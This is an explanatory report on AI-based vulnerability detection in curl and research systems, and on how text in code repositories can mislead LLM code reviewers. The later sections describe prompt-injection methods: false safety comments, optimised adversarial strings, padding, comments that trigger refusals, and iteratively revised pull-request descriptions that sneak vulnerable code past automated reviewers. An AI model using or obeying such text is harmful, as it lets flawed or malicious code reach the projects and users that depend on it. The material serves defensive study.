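AI tools were also finding real flaws in curl during these months. Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, used them to find about 50 bugs, the Swedish journal Elektroniktidningen reported. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 17 October 2025, the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI-based scanners, ZeroPath and AISLE, and fixed the about 15% that were real problems. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 13 December 2025 that two of the six reports curl received in one week of December were slop, but that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities the project was about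 to announce. A rule against AI-assisted reports would have excluded the reports of those vulnerabilities as well as the slop.

Reports to curl improved from March 2026. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Besides the confirmed vulnerabilities, about 43% of the year's curl reports described an ordinary bug, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, so roughly six in ten identified a real problem. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had rewarded in its first six years.

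Correct reports take time too. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). The reports are typically hundreds of lines long and repetitive. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could recover. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others can help assess them. Attackers can also read these reports, a risk Stenberg accepts for the less serious flaws.

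### How false alarms hide true ones

About 95% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in the first half of 2025 did not identify a real vulnerability. After many such reports, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong too, and may give it only a quick look. Security teams call this alert fatigue. False alarms can therefore also lead reviewers to dismiss real flaws.

A company can guard against this by having a second person check every dismissal, but that adds work. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, does this for alarms from its own static analyser, BkCheck. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five Tencent developers and reviewers, who estimated that each review takes about ten minutes. They also collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 (76%)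 were false. At ten minutes per review, the false alarms took about 109 hours, because each was reviewed twice, and the 105 real bugs took about 18 hours with one review each.

The real share of false alarms was probably higher, because Du and colleagues left out alarms on obsolete code and alarms whose surrounding code was unavailable. With these included, more than 90% of the alarms were false.

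### A static analyser and a model together

Static analysers and language models fail in different ways, so researchers have combined them. One approach uses the model to fill gaps in the analyser's lists. Suppose the login function read the visitor's name through `get_field`, a function that the project's developers wrote. CodeQL would report nothing because its lists would not include `get_field` as a source of untrusted input. A model could infer from the function's name and code that it returns untrusted input.

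In IRIS, a research system for Java, a language model labels the project's functions and their parameters as possible sources of untrusted data or as dangerous destinations. IRIS inserts these labels into prepared CodeQL queries, and CodeQL traces the paths from the sources to the destinations. With GPT-4, IRIS found 55 flaws in a benchmark of Java projects, while CodeQL alone found 27, according to *Less Is More* (2026), a study of how much of such a system a model should control.

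An alert from IRIS shows that CodeQL can trace a path between two points the model has labelled, but not that an attacker can send data along that path or that the data would do harm. Wrong labels create false paths, and IRIS can miss a flaw if the model fails to label a point. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) tested IRIS's labels on 132 known Java flaws, using both CodeQL's own queries and new ones written by a model. The best combination used the new queries and produced 82 correct alerts and 383 false ones, a precision of 18%. *vEcho* (2026), which presents a rival system, points out that IRIS also cannot look beyond the paths that CodeQL scans. It can therefore miss flaws that involve no suspicious path, such as a missing access check.

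The other approach starts with the analyser's alerts and has the model dismiss the false ones. *ZeroFalse* (2025) gives the model the path the analyser traced, along with guidance on the type of flaw. LLM4PFA, the research system that checks CodeQL alerts, also extracts the conditions that must hold along the path. An agent then reads the other functions involved and judges whether all those conditions can hold at once. For instance, if the program returns early whenever a divisor is zero, an alert about division by zero further down is false.

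Du and colleagues tested LLM4PFA on the Tencent alarms and compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same models for a verdict.

| Model | False alarms removed, plain prompt | Real bugs dismissed, plain prompt | False alarms removed, LLM4PFA | Real bugs dismissed, LLM4PFA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 98% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 94% | 12% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 52% | 38% | 98% | 21% |
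| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 16% | 95% | 14% |

The paths and conditions made a large difference. With a plain prompt, the models removed at most about half of the false alarms, and GPT-4o and Qwen-3-Coder also dismissed more than a third of the real bugs. With LLM4PFA and Claude Opus 4, a developer would receive about 112 alarms, 92 of them real, instead of 433. The filter took 17 seconds and cost $0.12 per alarm, a small fraction of the cost of a human review.

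But the filter also discarded roughly 320 alarms, including about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that such a filter could replace at least one round of human review. A team could also move the discarded alarms to the bottom of the list instead of deleting them, so that someone can review them when there is time.

Agrawal and Ahi (2025) report an even larger improvement in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*. They combined Semgrep, a static analyser, with a small model they trained to judge its alerts, and tested the system on 25 open-source projects. False alarms fell from 225 to 20. In one case, Semgrep had reported an SQL injection because a user's ID became part of a database command, as the name does in the login function. But the program first converted the ID to an integer, which cannot contain a quotation mark, so the model correctly dismissed the alert.

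The system's reported recall of 100% is less convincing. Agrawal and Ahi measured it against a list of 170 real flaws, the same number their system found. Real repositories of this size probably contain other flaws that the system missed and the list omits.

### When only one of two tools raises an alert

A team that runs both a static analyser and a language model has to decide what to do when only one of them reports a flaw. Suppose the analyser misses 30 of every 100 flaws and the model misses 10, and let x be the number that both miss. If the team accepts an alert from either tool, it misses only those x flaws. If it accepts an alert only when both tools report the flaw, it misses every flaw that at least one of them misses, which is 30 + 10 − x.

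If the errors are independent, the model misses 10% of the 30 flaws the analyser missed, the same share as it misses of the others. Both tools then miss three flaws, so x is 3. If all ten of the model's misses are among those 30, x is 10.

| Relation between the misses | Missed if either alert is enough | Missed if both tools must agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 3 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| The analyser also misses all that the model misses | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
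| No flaw escapes both tools | 0 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

If the analyser also misses all ten flaws that the model misses, adding it finds no more flaws. Requiring both tools to agree always misses at least 30, because the analyser misses that many on its own.

The stricter rule makes up for this with fewer false alarms. Suppose the analyser wrongly flags 20% of sound functions and the model 10%, again independently. Among 1,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, accepting either alert gives about 49 correct reports and 266 false ones. Requiring both gives about 32 correct reports and 19 false ones. Precision rises from 15% to 62%, but 17 more flaws go unreported. LLM4PFA follows the stricter rule, since it keeps an analyser's alert only if the model accepts it.

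In practice, two tools' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both tools can lack the same information. Li, Jiang and colleagues supplied a list of memory functions that helped CodeQL and both coding agents, so the tools had probably been missing some of the same leaks for the same reason. A team can measure the overlap by running both tools on known flaws and counting how many both miss.

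### A second model as judge

A second model can check the first one's findings at little cost, as in the Balanced tier of GitHub's Copilot code review. Agreement between the two models suggests that an explanation is plausible but doesn't prove it correct. However, in the study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, people agreed with most of the Codex verdicts they rechecked.

A scan of curl in May 2026 shows where a model's own checks can fall short. The scan used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. According to the scan's report, several instances of the model read the source files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw against the code before recording it. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

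Curl's security team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities and confirmed one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, three concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model's checking may well have removed most invented flaws. It was worse at judging which real behaviour counted as a vulnerability, which depends partly on what a project has promised its users.

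A model judge also does badly when it lacks the facts it needs. *LLM as a Judge*, by Burton, Shala and Das, describes a test at the security company Trend Micro in which GPT-4 assessed another model's answers. GPT-4 did not notice that one answer recommended installing a Python package, `mlj`, that did not exist. MLJ is software for the Julia language. The researchers solved the problem by having a program look up each name in the public package registry.

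The test covered models' answers, not reports of flaws in code, but the same limit applies to both. If a detector raises a false alarm because its excerpt doesn't show how `erealloc` behaves, a second model given the same excerpt will probably confirm it. The second model is more useful if it can open the missing file, read the documentation or check a fixed source such as a registry.

### Proof by running the program

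Running the program can show whether a reported failure happens. For memory flaws, developers build the program with a memory-error detector, which adds a check to each memory access. The detector stops the program if the program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, or uses memory it has already released. Without the detector, the program might continue with damaged data and appear to work.

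CVE-2017-7875, the flaw in which a message is too long for its length counter, would be easy to test in this way. The tester sends the program a message of more than 65,535 characters. The detector stops the program at the first write past the end of the reserved memory and prints the line of code and the chain of calls that led there. This proves that the flaw exists and that the tester's input reaches it, and anyone with the same version of the program can repeat the test. In the repaired version, the same message causes no error.

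The proof holds only for the route the test takes. A test that calls an internal function directly might pass it values that the rest of the program never would, and so crash code that is safe in use. To show that an attacker can reach the flaw, the test has to start from something an attacker controls, such as a network message or an uploaded file.

Other flaws need a different sign of failure. For the login function, the sign could be a successful login without a valid password. For a missing access check, the tester has to know who should have access, because the program runs normally but shows the data to the wrong person.

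### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' systems had to automatically find flaws in open-source software, prove that they existed and patch them. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that won the $3 million second prize, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction and that the scoring also rewarded speed and accuracy. Seven teams reached the final, and the results came out on 8 August 2025.

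The organisers had planted 70 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), in an average of 45 minutes. The organisers could confirm these findings reliably because they knew what they had planted. But the figures combine the results of all seven systems, and perhaps no single system came close to 77%. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than those developers introduce by accident.

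The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. According to DARPA's figures, three of the 11 patches came without an input that proved the flaw. ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped to run the competition, stated in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that teams were still disclosing the 18 flaws to the affected projects. At that point, these flaws therefore had weaker confirmation than the planted ones.

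The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted or real. DARPA also gave a much lower figure of about $152 per successful task, where a task could be a proof, a patch or an assessment of a report. At that price, $359,000 would cover about 2,400 successful tasks, so the calculation must count most flaws many times.

### Forty-five reproducible findings in curl

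Stenberg has also described an agent search in which every finding came with a reproducer, a small program or set of commands that triggers the reported problem. In late October 2026 curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches, and curl's maintainers assessed all of them.

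They confirmed five of the 45 findings (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, so 41 findings (91%) identified real problems. Three of the others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. That model-written report described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it claimed to fix. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

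A reproducer can demonstrate a bug without showing that it endangers anyone. Curl's library has hundreds of options, and Stenberg writes that models now find strange combinations of them that real applications are unlikely to use. A reproducer can reliably trigger a bug in such a combination even if no attacker could exploit it. Deciding whether the bug matters requires knowing how people use the library, which curl's maintainers are well placed to judge.

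The maintainers have reasons to reject reports, so their verdicts are not neutral. Curl had recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities and might have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. The maintainers are also overworked, and every confirmed vulnerability means an advisory, a CVE entry and an update for users. Stenberg says he wants to decline more reports of flaws that harm no real user. The assessments are public, so outsiders can object, and the project will reconsider if they make a convincing case.

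Other searches of curl produced a similar gap between reported issues and confirmed vulnerabilities. A security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported 22 issues in June. The curl project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by 12 June, according to Stenberg's newsletter. Curl is an unusually hard target because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes by May. Mythos found more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, said that elite human researchers could have found every one of them, so the advantage was speed.

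### When nobody can reproduce the flaw

A successful reproduction proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one does not prove that the code is safe, because the person or model may have written a poor test. SAST-Genius produced working attacks for about 70% of the exploitable flaws in its evaluation, so a team that discarded every finding without a working attack would have missed the rest.

Some flaws appear only under rare conditions. In his newsletter of 8 August 2025, Stenberg wrote that he had spent several hours on a reported problem in curl that occurred reliably only with several hundred transfers running at once. The cause was a real mistake in the code that tracks transfers. Someone who tested the report with ten transfers would probably have seen nothing wrong.

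Timing and memory layout can make a flaw hard to trigger even when the tester knows where it is. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering it, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Even after 3,000 attempts, there is a 5% chance that none has triggered the flaw, and an attacker can keep trying.

The test environment also matters. CVE-2026-92392, one of curl's worst flaws in years, is a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using memory it has already released. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner and supplied a complete test environment in which an attack could run code on the victim's machine. Elsewhere, success depends on the processor, the operating system and the versions of several libraries, and the most likely result is a crash, so the curl project rated the flaw high rather than critical. A team that tried the attack on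 a different system could easily have wrongly dismissed the report when the attack failed.

A scan that finds nothing can miss vulnerabilities, just as a failed test of a single finding can be wrong. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells a competing scanner and has an interest in the comparison, but curl's own release notes support the general point. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that version 8.23.0, scheduled for 14 October, would fix 22 vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-92392 was one of them.

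## How can text in a code repository mislead the model that reads it?

No attacker caused the errors in curl's reports or in the accuracy tests. But someone who wants a flaw to go unnoticed can try to cause such errors on purpose, because a detector also reads text that has no effect on the program. Whoever submits the login function chooses the comment above it, its variable names and the pull request description, even though they cannot change the detector.

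### One sequence of tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. A detector's input contains an instruction to look for vulnerabilities, followed by the code, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. The login function has a similar weakness, because it mixes the visitor's input into its SQL command.

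Parameterised queries solve SQL injection completely, but language models have no equivalent, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model just predicts the next token, and no rule makes it treat some tokens only as data. He therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

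Developers mark the parts of a model's input with labels called roles, which separate the user's request from other material, such as a file that an agent has opened. Models are trained to use such a file as information without obeying instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether models keep track of these labels. They put the same passages of web text under each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

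The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With the correct labels, the classifier rated the reasoning passages 85% likely, on average, to be the model's reasoning. The average was still 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's text, because the style of the passages outweighed their label.

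Style also affected what models did. Ye and colleagues wrote false reasoning in a model's characteristic style and inserted it into harmful requests, and the models complied 61% of the time. When they rephrased the same arguments in a different style, compliance fell to 10%. These experiments help explain why labels are a weak barrier, but none involved code review, so they don't show how often a reviewer would be deceived.

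### From web pages to code review

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what its user wants. The term dates from 2022, when most known attacks came from users who typed the text into a chatbot themselves, often to get round its restrictions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no direct access to the system leaves text where a model will retrieve it. They found, for example, that text on a web page could steer the Bing assistant reading it, even if human visitors couldn't see the text.

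Greshake and colleagues noted that an attacker could put misleading text in code that other projects import, or in documentation files that a model searches. They foresaw harms including false summaries of documents and unauthorised use of a model's tools. In code review, these correspond to a false verdict on the code and an agent controlled by the attacker.

An automated code reviewer reads strangers' work as its main task, whereas a web assistant may only occasionally come across a hostile page. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) divides a coding assistant's input into a region D, which the developer wrote, and an untrusted region U, which contains forum snippets, library examples, shared files, the output of other models and similar material. The model works from D and U together, and nothing in the combined text reliably shows which region a comment came from.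 When a reviewer assesses an outsider's pull request, everything it has to judge belongs to U.

Misleading text in a repository affects a model during normal use, and the attacker needs no access to the model's training. In training-data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker changes the model itself by planting examples in the data it learns from. Munir and colleagues found that models that write code usually produced flawed code when a comment called for it. A detector has a different task, because the code already exists and can contradict the comment.

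### Four ways to change the verdict

An attacker could use a comment in the login function to tell the model to leave the function out of its report. This works only if the model treats the comment as a command. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, excluded such blatant commands from his tests because he expected human reviewers to catch them. That protection is missing if the model reads the change before any person does.

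A false safety claim is a statement that the code is safe when it is not, with no instruction to the model. In the login example, the attacker might write that an earlier component has already cleaned the visitor's input. Weighing such information is part of a review, so the model can follow its user's instructions and still reach the wrong verdict. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would therefore not stop this attack. Some researchers, including Thornton, still count it as a form of indirect prompt injection.

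How easily a model can detect a false claim depends on where the evidence is. If a comment falsely describes the login query as parameterised, the model can see in the code below it that the function joins strings. If the comment says that a separate gateway rejects dangerous input, the model would need the gateway's settings to check. Thornton used both kinds of claim, as well as invented records of security reviews and false arguments that cited real CVE numbers and standards.

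An attacker can also use text that means nothing to a person. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, searched for strings that raise this score:

J = log p(benign) − log p(vulnerable)

p is the probability the model gives to each verdict. If it gives 10% to "benign" and 90% to "vulnerable", J is about −2.2. When J is above zero, "benign" is the more likely answer. The search uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which token changes would raise J, and repeatedly makes small changes that increase it. The researchers averaged J over ten flawed functions to find a single string that would also work on other code.

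They placed the string in a comment, in a variable name, or in code that the compiler skips or that never runs. In the login function, an attacker could replace every occurrence of the variable `name` with such a string, and the function would still build its query unsafely. Random characters are much less effective, so clutter alone does not explain the result. Finding such a string requires access to a model's internals, but a string found on one model can also work on another.

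The fourth mechanism is volume. An attacker could place the login function in a very long file and explain every harmless part at length. For each token it generates, a model distributes a limited amount of attention over the earlier text, so extra text can reduce the attention given to the flawed lines. Every added sentence can be true, so a search for false claims would find nothing. Thornton tested long, accurate comments on harmless code together with brief, dismissive comments beside the flaw. This design cannot measure the effect of volume alone because it also includes a false safety claim.

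Attackers can also exploit a model's safety training. *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes a code comment that makes a model refuse to analyse malware. A refusal leaves the malware unreported, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model that the code is harmless.

### Who can write what the model reads

| Channel | Who can write to it | What it can legitimately tell a reviewer |
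|---|---|---|
| Comments and names in a proposed change | The author of the pull request | What each part of the new code is for |
| Comments and names in accepted code | Past contributors, employees, or anyone who takes over their accounts | How other parts of the program behave |
| Documentation | The same people, and the author of a pull request that changes it | Intended behaviour and security rules |
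| Pull-request title, description and commit messages | The author of the pull request | Why the change is needed |
| Issues (public reports of bugs and requests) | On most public projects, anyone with an account | What went wrong and how to reproduce it |
| Dependencies (packages the project imports) | Each package's developers, or anyone who takes over their accounts | How imported functions behave |

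On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open a pull request, and an automated reviewer may read its description before any maintainer does. A dependency takes more effort to compromise but can affect many more projects. Munir and colleagues cite 2019 research that found a single popular package can reach more than 100,000 others that depend on it.

Some projects also keep files of instructions that coding assistants are supposed to follow. If an AI reviewer reads these files from the submitted version of the repository, the pull request's author can rewrite the reviewer's instructions. GitHub's AI Scan avoids this risk by ignoring such files.

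### What an attacker may want

An attacker who wants to get vulnerable or malicious code accepted only has to make the detector miss one real flaw. The attacker may even prefer that the detector work normally on everything else, since a detector that suddenly reported nothing would attract attention.

Attackers may also try to create false findings. These can use up maintainers' time, hide a real warning or block someone else's change. They can also lead a developer to accept a harmful repair, like the patch sent to curl that would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to fix.

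There is less evidence that attackers can readily do this. When Alexopoulos and colleagues told models that a file contained a particular type of flaw, the share of patched files that Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged rose from 68% to 82%. The share changed by at most about five percentage points for the other five models, but they already flagged most patched files, which left little room for an increase. The researchers put the statement in the prompt, which an outside attacker would not normally control.

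The third goal is to make an agent act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a July 2026 demonstration in which text in a library's files led Claude Code and Codex to run a malicious program while reviewing the library. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. A detector that can only return a verdict can do no more harm than a wrong verdict, but if it can also run commands, the possible damage depends on what those commands can reach.

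### Why a detector cannot simply ignore comments

Comments also contain true information that may be missing from the code the model is given. When GPT-4o wrongly flagged the repaired version of CVE-2017-7875, it lacked the information that the project's `erealloc` function ends the program if it cannot get memory. A one-line comment could have supplied that fact. In a project whose `erealloc` returns nothing on failure, the same comment would be a false safety claim. The model could tell the true comment from the false one only by finding the function's definition.

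A team could delete all comments before the review, but Thornton found that this made weaker models miss more flaws, and names in the code could still mislead the model. Replacing every name with a neutral one would prevent that but would also remove useful information. For example, a model can tell that the login function compares passwords in plain text largely because a variable is called `password`.

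Removing the pull request's description has a similar drawback. A developer may delete a check on the visitor's input because another component now performs it, and the description may be the only place where this is recorded. Without it, a reviewer is likely to object to a sound change. If the team instead tells the model not to believe claims it cannot verify, the model will probably raise the same objection whenever it cannot open the other component.

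### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of the flaws a detector found in the unaltered code that it misses after the attack. If a detector finds eight of a test's ten flaws in the unaltered code and misses two of those eight after the attack, the attack success rate is 2/8, or 25%.

The attack's success rate excludes the two flaws that A missed from the start, because the attack had no detection to suppress. A misses four of the ten flaws after the attack, but a success rate of 40% would include two misses that the attack did not cause. Dividing the two new misses by all ten flaws gives 20%, which makes the detector look more robust than it is. Sun and colleagues exclude flaws missed from the start to avoid overstating robustness in this way.

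The attack success rate needs to be read together with the detector's recall:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws found before the attack | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Of these, missed after it | 2 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 100% |
| Fall in recall | 20 points | 20 points |

The fall in recall equals the original recall multiplied by the attack success rate. Detector A originally finds 80% of the vulnerabilities, and the attack makes it miss 25% of those, so its recall falls by 20 percentage points. The attack makes detector B miss everything it originally found, but that was only 20% of the vulnerabilities, so its recall also falls by 20 points.

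Random variation can look like a successful attack. If a detector finds each of eight flaws in 90% of runs, a second run on unaltered code will miss 0.8 of them on average, which gives an apparent attack success rate of 10%. Researchers can estimate this effect by repeating the scan without the attack. Altering the code can also cause the detector to find a flaw it had missed, but the attack success rate does not count these gains. Thornton instead measures the change in the overall miss rate, in which newly found flaws offset newly missed ones.

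### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An attacker writes a fixed attack once, without seeing the detector's answers, but revises an adaptive attack in response to them. Thornton tested fixed attacks. He assumed that the attacker knows a language model will review the code, but not which model or what instructions it has.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks filled standard templates with claims about authority or correctness. In the adaptive attacks, a language model wrote a description for a harmful pull request and submitted it to a private copy of the project's review system. If the reviewer rejected the change, the attacking model revised the description to answer the objections, up to ten times. The templates had almost no effect, but the revised descriptions nearly always succeeded.

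Repeated attempts raise the chance of success even without feedback. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 11 succeeds is about 69% (1 − 0.9^11). But repetition alone does not explain most of the difference here. When the researchers resubmitted the same change or generated new descriptions without using the objections, they had much less success with the same number of reviews.

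A detector that resists a fixed attack may still fail against an attacker who can test and revise the attack beforehand. Each attempt cost Alexopoulos and colleagues less than $2 on average. Open-source projects often publish their review instructions, and an attacker can buy access to the same commercial reviewer that a company uses. A detector that exists only inside one company is harder to copy. David C suggests that defenders watch for failed attempts while an attacker is still refining an attack, but if the attacker practises on a private copy, the defender's logs contain only the final version.

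## Can false comments and descriptions persuade a model that flawed code is safe?

Tests of false safety claims in 2026 produced very different results. When Thornton added false comments to flawed code, eight models found about as many flaws as before. In Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), reassuring comments made one model miss many malicious scripts and made others more likely to flag scripts as malicious. Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past automated reviewers. The tests differed in the code, the models and, above all, the attacker's effort, which explains much of the disagreement.

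### Comments written in advance

Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and prepared several sets of comments for each program without changing the code. He mainly compared code with no comments to code with false comments claiming, for example, that a security team had approved the code or that another component checked the input. Five commercial models and three open ones, which anyone can download and run, reviewed the programs in 9,366 trials. The table gives the results for a plain request to find vulnerabilities.

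| Model | Flaws found without comments | Newly missed with false comments | Newly found with false comments | Flaws found with false comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 5 | 2 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 1 | 0 | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 3 | 2 | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 1 | 5 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 12 | 11 | 71.0% |
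| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 10 | 12 | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 12 | 17 | 58.0% |

No model's detection rate changed by more than five percentage points, and three models found more flaws with the false comments. Thornton tested whether chance could explain the changes. If the comments make no difference on average, a changed verdict is as likely to be a new detection as a new miss. DeepSeek Chat had the most uneven split by this test, with one new miss and five new detections, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

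More elaborate comments, such as invented review records, were no more effective. But Thornton tested these only on the first 30 programs, which happened to be easier than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had found all 30 flaws when the code had no comments, so this part of the test provides little evidence about flaws that a model only just notices.

The models missed some flaws regardless of the comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a flaw in a login check whose running time revealed secret data. (A check that compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first difference takes slightly longer when more of the initial characters are correct.) Three missed a race condition, in which a program checks whether an action is allowed and an attacker changes the situation before the program acts. Three also missed a flaw in a Java program whose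 access rules were each correct alone but left a gap when combined. Without an attacker, the commercial models missed 4% to 11% of the flaws and the open models missed 28% to 47%. Thornton concludes that difficult flaws are a greater problem than false comments.

### Changed verdicts behind an unchanged average

Llama's verdict changed on 23 of the 100 programs when the false comments were added, although the number of flaws it found only fell from 72 to 71. It missed 12 flaws that it had found before and found 11 that it had missed. An attacker trying to hide one particular flaw would care about the 12 misses, because the 11 new detections were in other programs. The attack success rate, which is the usual measure, was 17% (12 of 72) for Llama and 1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

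However, the comments may not have caused these changes. Suppose Llama always finds 49 of the flaws, never finds five, and finds each of the other 46 in half of its runs. It would then find 72 on average, and two runs on the same code would disagree about 23 flaws on average, roughly half in each direction. This matches what Thornton observed, but the results would look the same if Llama's answers never varied and the comments had hidden 12 flaws while drawing attention to 11 others.

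Thornton ran each combination of program, comments, model and instructions only once, so his data cannot show whether the comments or random variation caused the 23 changes. A second run on the uncommented code would have helped to estimate the random variation. If the two runs had disagreed about only five flaws, most of the 23 changes would have come from the comments. Thornton defends the single runs by arguing that the leading models give nearly the same verdict each time at the low temperature he used. If that were also true of Llama, the comments would have caused most of the changes.

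The test also does not rule out a moderate average effect on the weaker models. Llama changed 23 verdicts, which gives a usual margin of error of about nine points either way, so the false comments could have raised its miss rate by as much as ten points. A large average effect is much less likely for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed one verdict in 100.

The scoring may have hidden some successful attacks. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, such as the name of the vulnerability type. A model that accepted a false comment and repeated its claim that the code had no injection risk could be credited with finding the injection. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because he used the same keywords for both versions, but this error can occur only in the version with a comment. He checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments by hand and found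 one such repetition, so the problem is probably small.

The programs also all contained flaws and were only 15 to 60 lines long, so the results do not show how many false alarms the models would raise on safe code or how well they would perform on a large project. Thornton wrote the comments in advance, so he did not test what an attacker could achieve by revising them.

### Reassurance in malicious scripts

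Attackers have already tried using false comments. In March 2026 Cloudflare, whose network hosts and protects websites, found a script containing thousands of lines of repeated reassurance to AI reviewers, in several languages. Someone had uploaded it to Workers, Cloudflare's service for running customers' programs. Cloudflare uses language models to check such scripts for abuse, and it set up an experiment to measure the effect of the comments.

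The researchers took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing, and about a third relayed internet traffic in ways that broke Cloudflare's rules. They inserted between one and 1,000 reassuring comments, in five languages, at random points in each script and asked seven unnamed models to judge the scripts. The test included no harmless scripts, so a model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%.

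With 20 comments in English, the detection rate of one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%, too large a drop to be chance, while another's rose from 65% to 75%. The three most advanced models detected as many scripts as before or slightly more. The average for the seven models barely moved, from 68.0% to 67.4%, because here too gains in some models offset losses in others.

The cheap model that lost 23 points may have been worse at detection to begin with than its 90% suggests. It could read only 376 KB of a script, and 33 of the 100 scripts were larger than 3 MB. To reach 90%, it must have flagged at least 20 or so of those large scripts after reading no more than an eighth of each. Perhaps it flagged scripts on very little evidence, and the comments removed some of those weakly supported flags. Testing it on harmless scripts would have shown whether this was so.

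Heavy repetition usually backfired. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more of the scripts than they had without any, and one went from 65% to 91%. Someone writing a legitimate script has little reason to declare it harmless a thousand times, so the comments themselves became evidence of bad intent. The language of the comments also affected detection for some models. One detected 68% of the scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% with 1,000 Russian ones. At this volume, two of the advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. If a pipeline blocks a script only on a clear verdict of "malicious", such an answer lets the script through.

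### Sparse comments or large files?

Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each script the comments took up. When comments made up less than 1% of a script, the models detected 53% of the scripts, compared with 67% without added comments. Cloudflare concludes that reassuring comments work best in small amounts, but its figures for scripts of different sizes suggest another explanation.

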